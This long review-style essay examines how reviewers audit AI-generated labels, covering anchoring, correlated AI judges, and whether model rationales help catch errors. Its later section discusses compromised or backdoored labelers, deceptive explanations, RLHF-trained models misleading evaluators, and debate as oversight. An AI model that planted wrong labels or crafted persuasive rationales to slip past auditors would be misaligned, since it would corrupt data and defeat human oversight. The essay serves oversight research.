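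If a reviewer copies every machine label, the catch rate and the false-flag rate are both zero, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure with an automated checker. The checker flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where people had confirmed 23 defects, so the correction could recover none.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to an AI judge that marks a chatbot's answers as correct or incorrect. They use a human-labeled calibration sample to estimate how often the judge is right, and they treat those labels as the truth. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge is right on 80% of answers, whether the answer is correct or not. The judge marks 74% of the answers as correct, and the correction recovers the 90%.

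If the half-copying reviewer labels the calibration sample, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the judge appears to be 85.5% accurate and the chatbot's corrected score is 84%. If the same reviewer works blind, the judge appears to be only 71% accurate and the corrected score is an impossible 107%. The calibration labels therefore have to be accurate as well as independent. Some statistical methods allow for an imperfect standard, but *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it compared performed poorly when the errors of the test and the standard were dependent.

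### Why more reviewers may not help

A developer whose reviewers each catch 40% of errors might assign three of them to every label. Each reviewer misses 60% of errors, so if their misses are independent, all three miss a given error with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and together they catch about 78%. If they all miss the same errors, together they catch 40%, the same as one reviewer.

In these figures, an error counts as caught if any reviewer flags it. This rule also raises the false-flag rate, from 2% for one reviewer to nearly 6% for three if false flags are independent. Requiring at least two of the three to flag an error would catch only 35% of errors even if misses were independent, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

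Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other. Suppose half the wrong labels contain an obvious slip, which each reviewer catches 75% of the time, and half break an obscure rule, which each catches 5% of the time. Each reviewer then catches 40% of the errors on average. Three reviewers together catch 98% of the slips but only 14% of the rule violations, or 56% of all errors. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, reviewers similarly caught most typing mistakes but few violations of the accounting rules.

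Adding AI judges to the panel brings in more shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five open models with two prompts each, and had them choose the better of two answers. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was .21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

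which comes to about 3.5 for the ten. At that correlation, no panel of any size would be worth more than about five. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of .56, which makes them worth 1.4 judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine members of a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, about 50 cases where independence predicts fewer than one.

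The effective number describes how noisy a panel's average is, and a panel with a low number can still be accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, the majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven judges of mixed quality, equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, was right 91.5% of the time. The effective number matters more when an auditor uses the votes as evidence. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that accounted for the correlation between votes did not.

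Sending one label back for repeated approval has the same weakness. In the copying model, the half-copying reviewer approves 92.5% of correct labels and 57.5% of wrong ones, so an auditor who starts out 80% sure of a label should be 87% sure after one approval. Five independent approvals would justify 98%, but if each later reviewer would repeat the first one's answer, the figure should stay at 87%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a labeler that prefers the longer of two answers, followed by judges with the same preference. They show that under some conditions no number of pass-or-fail inspections can distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that a shared bias supports, although obtaining a fresh label sometimes can.

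### Correcting labels and measuring the machine

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine often ought to defer to it. In the copying model, the accuracy of the reviewer's final answers is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*, where *c* is the share of labels the reviewer copies, *a* is the machine's accuracy and *h* is the reviewer's own accuracy. This rises with copying whenever the machine is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 85%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the machine is right in 77% of cases. A reviewer who always kept their own answer would raise the number of errors in 1,000 labels from 50 to 150.

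This is a good argument when the purpose of the review is to correct the labels. It also implies that a reviewer who always defers is unnecessary, since the labels would be 95% right without them. To improve the labels, the reviewer has to overrule the machine sometimes, but only with strong evidence. In the Suez Canal example, someone who has looked up the date has good reason to overrule the machine, even if their unaided guesses are usually worse than its labels.

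In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing error annotations of translated texts. The annotations came from the raters themselves, other people or an automatic system. Revision increased the average number of marked errors in all three cases, and the raters changed the automatic annotations most. This helps a developer who wants a fuller list of translation errors, but the revised list is less suitable for calculating how many errors the automatic system missed, because raters starting from an unannotated text might have found different ones.

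When an audit is meant to measure the machine's accuracy, a reviewer who defers to the machine removes the evidence the audit needs. Without seeing the machine's labels, the reviewer who is right 85% of the time disagrees with about 185 of the 1,000, including 42 or 43 of the machine's 50 errors. Someone with time to settle those disagreements could find most of the errors by examining fewer than a fifth of the items. Even if nobody settles them, and although most are the reviewer's own mistakes, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (18.5% − 15%) ÷ (85% − 15%), which is the true error rate of 5%. The reviewer who sensibly defers flags nothing, and would also flag nothing if the machine were right only 60% of the time.

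*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* similarly distinguishes between people who correct an AI judge's scores and people who grade a test set before seeing any score. It points out that when developers feed the corrections back to the judge as examples, any anchoring in them contaminates the signal meant to improve it. It also criticizes unaided grading, because people interpret a complicated scoring guide differently and revise their criteria as they go. Hiding the score is therefore only part of making human grading reliable enough to measure a machine.

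When reviewers correct a machine's suggested labels, the resulting labels may be the best available training data and still be unsuitable for evaluating that machine. In the vaccination experiment, for example, such labels inflated GPT-4's F1.

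## Do the machine's reasons help reviewers catch its errors?

An AI labeler can easily print a rationale beside every label. If the label is wrong, the rationale may contain an error too, and a reviewer who notices it knows where to look. For example, if the rationale for preferring the long answer about the Suez Canal is that the canal opened in 1859, the reviewer has one fact to look up. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes this hope, but reports that explanations have worked much less well than expected.

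Reviewers may read the reason instead of checking the item. When a person gives a clear explanation, it is often a decent sign of knowledge, since people who don't understand a question usually struggle to explain the answer. Fluency is a much weaker sign with a language model, which can write an equally smooth paragraph for a right or wrong label. Even an ordinary labeler writes persuasive reasons for its mistakes, though one trained to mislead its reviewers would be a harder problem.

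### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied real decisions at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the 2024 competition on health equity, 228 screeners judged whether 48 proposals met the minimum standard for the next round. The 72 screeners who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it counted as experts. The rubric included both objective and subjective criteria.

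The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and the same recommendation with written reasons.

With either kind of help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with reasons, and experts were as susceptible as other screeners. Mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds also overrode it more often, especially if they had its reasons. But people who already doubt a recommendation may click more, so this does not show that the reasons made screeners look more closely.

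The reported effect on decision quality differs between versions of the study. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analyzed 3,002 decisions and found that AI recommendations, with or without reasons, led to better screening than no AI. Adding reasons increased compliance but didn't improve decisions further. According to the 2026 abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published with a webinar announcement, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The abstract reports that screeners who were given reasons too readily followed recommendations to reject, and turned down many more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through.

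Both versions have the same numbers of screeners and proposals, so the harsher conclusion presumably comes from a different analysis. In both, reasons made people more compliant but did not make their decisions better than a bare recommendation did. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with reasons is still better than no AI. A second-hand summary, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports agreement with GPT-4 at roughly 75% in both AI conditions, against 54% for people working alone. If those figures are right, the recommendation itself accounted for most of the increase in agreement, and the reasons mattered mainly for rejections.

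A mistaken rejection corresponds to a wrong label, and a screener who overrides it has caught an error. Lane and colleagues conclude that the reasons suppressed such overrides because screeners relied on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. They call the resulting state of mind an "illusion of explanatory depth", a phrase quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). The 2025 analysis supports their conclusion, since screeners agreed with the machine more when its text was persuasive and consistent across criteria. However, a rejection counted as mistaken if the expert panel disagreed with it, and such panels can be wrong about untried ideas.

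### Exam answers, with arguments on one side or both

Exam problems have known answers, so researchers can count missed errors more directly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. They chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but could not usually solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four correct and four incorrect, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

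Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards. Two more groups saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, either in full or as a summary. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
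| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply nearly the same shares of wrong answers accepted, for example 53% with no explanation and 55% with a full trace. The last column is the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

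Palod and colleagues' table does not support the sharp contrast they draw in their abstract. There, they call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people shown a full trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy (60.4%) equalled that of the two-sided group. Even one-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones.

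The paper's results for false trust are also evidence against its abstract. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% for every kind of explanation. They attribute the high rate in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge, but knowledge was equally limited in the other groups.

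The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. Compared with no explanation, two-sided arguments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, and one-sided arguments increased it by 3.8. Chance could easily produce either difference, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person made several judgments. The main text includes no significance tests for these differences. Two-sided arguments seem worth testing again with ten times as many people.

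Participants called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than for any other kind of explanation, although a different model had written it afterwards. They called the real trace helpful in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second, because most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong.

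A muddled trace may have worked as a warning. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. If so, rewriting a labeler's reasoning as a tidy paragraph would remove a warning that is useful to the reviewer.

### Why higher accuracy can hide more missed errors

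An explanation that makes people more agreeable will raise their accuracy whenever the machine is usually right. With two possible verdicts and a machine that is right with probability *a*,

accuracy = *a* × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (catch rate).

In Palod's experiment the machine was right half the time (*a* = 0.5). Compared with no explanation, the one-sided argument added about 5 points of accuracy and the two-sided version about 7. If people accepted answers at the same rates when the machine was right 95% of the time, the one-sided argument would add almost 13 points and the two-sided version still about 7. The one-sided argument would look clearly better, although reviewers who read it would let through 58% of the errors, compared with 47% for the two-sided version. Real reviewers would change their behaviour with a better machine, but the accuracy score would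 still be weighted towards agreeing with it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in all of them the AI was so much more accurate than the people that it would have done better alone. In the paper's own experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone on every task, but explanations helped no more than showing only the AI's confidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also concludes that explanations rarely enable people working with an AI to do better than either alone.

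### Longer and more persuasive reasons

Reviewers sometimes have information that the labeler lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether they use it. The 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted which applicants a hidden formula would select. For the first 20 applicants, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula. Participants knew that the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received that rating.

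Each participant first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw a message saying that the AI was thinking. A second read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third read three.

| With the personality rating available | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
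| Accuracy gained from having the rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Revealing the reasoning increased agreement with the AI by about 4 points, and people benefited less from what only they knew. That benefit was measured as improvement relative to the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was sensible and, according to Chen and colleagues, the reasoning had modestly raised accuracy. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so its final decisions were not necessarily 2 or 3 points worse. The rise in agreement does not depend on this comparison, and it occurred even though everyone had committed to an answer first.

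Tripling the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to agreement. Persuasive writing did not help much either in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues gave 320 people a table of facts about a student or a worker and asked whether the student would pass or the worker earned more than a certain income. All participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

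Accuracy did not differ detectably between the explanation styles, or between any of them and the bare prediction (p = .44). Compared with a bare prediction, the neutral explanation produced the clearest increase in how much people followed the AI. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow it more as the writing became more persuasive, but the effect tapered off with the extremely persuasive texts, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. People given explanations could still partly distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, but less well than people given none.

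An ordinary, sober paragraph seems to be enough to increase reviewers' agreement, so keeping a labeler's rationales short and free of hype does not solve the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any text at all, and attributes the increase in confidence to the presence of text. The readers in the study were language models judging energy forecasts, so this is weak evidence about people. It applies more directly to developers who have one model check another's labels and show it the rationale.

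Eye tracking suggests that reading a machine's explanation can take the place of checking its work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who received explanations with a scheduling system's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They did not accept significantly more advice, and their confidence did not change significantly, so reviewers may check less without agreeing more often.

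### A task where explanations helped a great deal

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found both the feared result and the hoped-for one, on different tasks. The first task used Raven matrices, visual puzzles in which a person works out the missing panel of a pattern. Each of 27 people answered every puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation (a written rationale or a heatmap of the picture). Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but average confidence on a five-point scale slipped from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, although accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%.

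In a second experiment, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues picked questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly. An error counted as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one, which is a stricter measure than the catch rate.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
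| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, which simply agreeing with the AI more often could not produce. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy, and they did much better than people who read explanations by experts. This is the best evidence that a rationale can help reviewers catch errors, and the gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss as noise. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because each group had only 20 people and four wrong answers to correct. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one is probably a copying mistake.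 Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Another of the paper's experiments gives weak evidence that explanations make people correct fewer errors. On Raven puzzles, 100 people worked in five groups, and those who read AI explanations corrected 16.2% of errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that the first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and asserted that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. The revised version reports that the differences in error correction between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came with answers from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

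Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between the puzzles and the law-school questions, so they cannot say which change made the difference. SmarterArticles suggests that it was whether reviewers could check the explanation. A reviewer who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can reread the argument to check, but one who reads a paragraph about a visual pattern has to work out what shapes it describes before testing it.

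### Is a rationale useful when it makes checking cheaper?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) generalized this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between relying on the AI and making the effort to engage with the task. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking sufficiently easier. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so one should expect no benefit.

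In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on those for harder mazes.

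A small calculation makes the logic more exact. Let *T* be the time it takes to check an item from scratch, *V* the time it takes with the help of the rationale, and *e* the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the label is wrong. Let *L* be the amount of time the reviewer would give up to avoid missing one error. If checking always reveals the truth, it is worth doing when it takes less time than *e* × *L*. A rationale therefore turns blind acceptance into a check only if

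*V* < *e* × *L* < *T*.

Suppose a full check takes three minutes, a check with the rationale takes 30 seconds, and catching an error is worth ten minutes of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer thinks 20% of labels are wrong, a check is worth up to two minutes, so the reviewer will check a label that comes with a rationale and accept one that doesn't. At 50%, a check is worth five minutes, so the reviewer checks either way and the rationale only saves time. At 2%, a check is worth 12 seconds, so the reviewer accepts the label either way. For the rationale to help catch errors, checking it must therefore take less time than the reviewer expects the check to be worth, as well as less time than doing the task.

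A well-written rationale may also lower *e*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, before the reviewer has checked anything. If the estimate falls to 4%, a check is worth only 24 seconds, so a 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile, even though the rationale has made checking six times faster. Whether a rationale leads to more checking or less depends on the task, which would explain why the experiments disagree.

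The account fits several of the results. At MIT Solve, reasons increased compliance on subjective criteria, where there is little to look up, but made no difference on objective ones. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, nobody could use a table of background facts to verify whether a particular student had passed, even after reading the explanation carefully. The results for Raven puzzles also fit, if written explanations of pictures are as laborious to check as they seem.

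Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. Vasconcelos and colleagues give reading comprehension as an example of a task where using the explanation takes about as much effort as the task itself. Yet the AI's explanations helped enormously with LSAT questions, which also require close reading, so one might have expected explanations to do little there. Someone could reply that they did reduce the effort of checking, but this is too easy to say afterwards. The account needs a measure of effort taken before anyone knows the result, as the last maze study attempted.

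The hiring experiment fits poorly for a different reason. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked the personality rating, so learning this took no effort. Participants still gave the AI's recommendation more weight when they could read its reasoning. Two-sided arguments, if they do help, would also fit poorly, because they give people more to read and may work by supplying an objection that the reader would not have thought of.

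Reviewers can also misjudge how useful a rationale is. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, gave participants acting as lenders an AI's predictions of who would default. In a secondary experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and improved their decisions. If a tool shows the rationale only when reviewers click a button, those who would benefit from it may not click.

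Whether a rationale helps reviewers catch a wrong label depends largely on which claim it lets them check. In the original Suez example, a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the long answer is more complete, but that answer still gives the wrong year. A rationale that had to quote each date in the answer beside a passage from a reference work would expose the error. A preference between two letters of condolence can't be checked against a reference work in this way, and a reason such as "warmer in tone" mostly helps the reviewer justify agreeing with the label.

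## Can a compromised labeler win over its human auditors with good arguments?

A compromised labeler is one that an attacker has altered to give wrong labels on chosen items. The attacker may have poisoned its training data or broken into the system that runs it. Its other labels can be as good as before, so its average accuracy hardly changes. If reviewers see a rationale beside every label, the wrong labels have rationales too.

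Honest labelers also produce convincing reasons for wrong labels, but nobody has chosen those reasons for their effect on the reader. An attacker can select rationales that reviewers accept and leave out the muddled ones that might have warned them. The attacker can also place errors where reviewers are weak, such as on technical questions that none of them could answer alone, whereas an honest model's errors occur where the model itself is weak.

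Random sampling alone may miss such an attack. Suppose the attacker wants one company's products to win every comparison, and 60 of the 20,000 comparisons in a batch involve those products. A random sample of 400 will contain about one of the 60 on average, and about 30% of samples will contain none. An auditor can draw extra items from sensitive topics, but reviewers still have to reject the labels despite the arguments for them.

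A labeler's explanations may expose a crude attack. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give wrong labels whenever a text contained a hidden signal, then asked them to explain those labels. The explanations were much less coherent than those for ordinary texts, and about 17% of them cited the hidden signal as the reason. The models had learned to give false labels but not to defend them, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who has also prepared the arguments.

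### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether a false label changes people's beliefs more when it comes with a false explanation. Each of 589 people judged 20 news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong.

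A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict reportedly lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. If label review works the same way, hiding the labeler's explanation would remove only the smaller part of a false label's influence.

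Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and it does not prove that the false arguments were better. If people's initial ratings were mostly right, honest explanations would mostly have confirmed them and left little to change, while deceptive ones would have contradicted them.

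Belief in false headlines also depended on whether the deceptive explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow from it if it were true. Belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

Suppose a labeler defends the wrong answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 by noting that the answer names Ferdinand de Lesseps. A reviewer who knows no history can still see that this doesn't show when the canal opened. If the rationale instead states that the first ships passed through in 1859, the label follows from it, and only someone who knows or looks up the date can object. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. This should help against careless deception, but not against a valid argument from a false premise.

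More recently, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reported that more than 200 study participants trusted wrong answers with adversarial explanations nearly as much as correct answers.

### Convincing errors without an attacker

Earlier experiments had shown that a model can mislead people without anyone tampering with it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true, and ChatGPT's explanations were right about 78% of all the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation was right and when it was wrong. It also gives results on the same claims for groups that never saw the explanation.

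| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Each claim has only two possible verdicts, so a person who judges it correctly when the explanation is wrong has caught the explanation's error. People who read the explanation caught its errors 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their overall accuracy was 74%, about the same as with the passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Each figure in the last column is based on only about 70 judgments, so the small differences there mean little, but the gap between 35% and 56% is statistically significant.

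Training can also make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval and had people judge the output from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Approval rose, but correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both times, evaluators caught 53% of the errors before training and 30% after training with a general reward model, which was based on the preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the rate fell from 70% to 52%.

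Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the training had given the question-answering model little chance of answering correctly (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed for the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed both faults and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened inputs in the programming setup, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

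Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article either.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but human evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty setup may even be the more relevant one for a compromised labeler, since an attacker would deliberately reward approval and ignore correctness. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a model trained to produce wrong solutions that would convince an automated checker. As training went on, people with limited time found its errors harder to spot.

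### Knowledge and direct checks

In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more after reading deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation. However, people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel better informed. The result is a reason to distrust reviewers' own reports of what they know, but it doesn't show that real knowledge is no help against false arguments.

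People who start with the right answer can still be argued out of it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a conversation with AI advisers. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. Only 49% of people who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Advisers arguing for the right answer did better, winning over 75% of the people who had begun with the wrong one.

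A task that people can check directly offers better protection, if they check thoroughly. Wen's students could run each program on their own test cases, and they caught more errors than the people judging answers about passages. But their catch rate dropped by 18 points, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs. Incorrect programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34. A reviewer who sees a wrong program pass two easy tests may be more confident in it than one who ran no tests.

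Direct checking may work especially well against arguments tuned to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the factors that made AI more persuasive in political conversations tended to make it less accurate. If the same is true of rationales, a persuasive one would contain more false statements for a careful reviewer to find, but the reviewer has to check them against a source that the labeler did not supply.

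### Setting a second model against the labeler

Checking every statement takes time, and some subjects are beyond the reviewer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Just showing reviewers an alternative answer does not seem to be enough to help them catch a model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Arguments for both sides helped more in the experiment by Si and colleagues, raising the catch rate from 35% to 56%, but they also made people reject more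 correct verdicts, as the table above shows. For exam answers, the benefit of two-sided explanations from an honest model was less certain.

Rahman and colleagues compared the single adviser with a debate between two advisers, running 448 sessions of each with GPT-4o. People were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing one adviser. Most of that advantage came from people with mainstream views on COVID-19, and among sceptics it was not statistically significant.

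The 60% figure is an average over advisers who argued for the right answer and advisers who argued for the wrong one, but an auditor of a compromised labeler needs separate figures. In the paper's breakdown, people who heard an adviser argue for the wrong answer were right in 61% of sessions beforehand and 37% afterwards. When the adviser argued for the right answer, people were right in 84% of sessions afterwards. If debate leads to 70% accuracy whichever side the labeler is on, auditors would catch 70% of wrong labels instead of 37%, but they would also flag 30% of correct labels instead of 16%.

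If a labeler is right 95% of the time, those rates would make the reviewers' answers 82% correct after a single argument and 70% after a debate. Debate is therefore a poor way to correct a whole batch from a good labeler. It makes more sense for items where an auditor suspects tampering, especially if somebody checks the flags afterwards.

A larger set of experiments found a more modest benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people who judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%. The percentages imply that only about 90 people were in the debate group, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected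 from guessing. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence brought accuracy to 65%, but letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges, so a developer cannot assume that an automated judge will benefit from it just because people do. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior beliefs to adopt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

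Earlier results are also mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them. It also reports mostly negative results from an experiment in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code. Carro and colleagues' review of the field reports that debate between models helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help without such an advantage. A second model that knows no more than the reviewer may have few counterarguments to a well-argued false label.

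The opposing debater also has to try to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes both debaters will faithfully argue against each other. In the experiments by Rahman and by Carro, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides. If both are copies of a compromised labeler, the one assigned to attack the false label may argue weakly. A model from another developer is safer, although it could have learned from the same poisoned data.

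### Withholding the rationale

The simplest defence against a persuasive explanation is not to show it. In Si's experiment, people who read only the Wikipedia passages caught 54% of ChatGPT's errors, while those who also read the explanation caught 43%. The explanation may have swayed people even when they had the evidence in front of them, but the sample was small and the difference could be chance.

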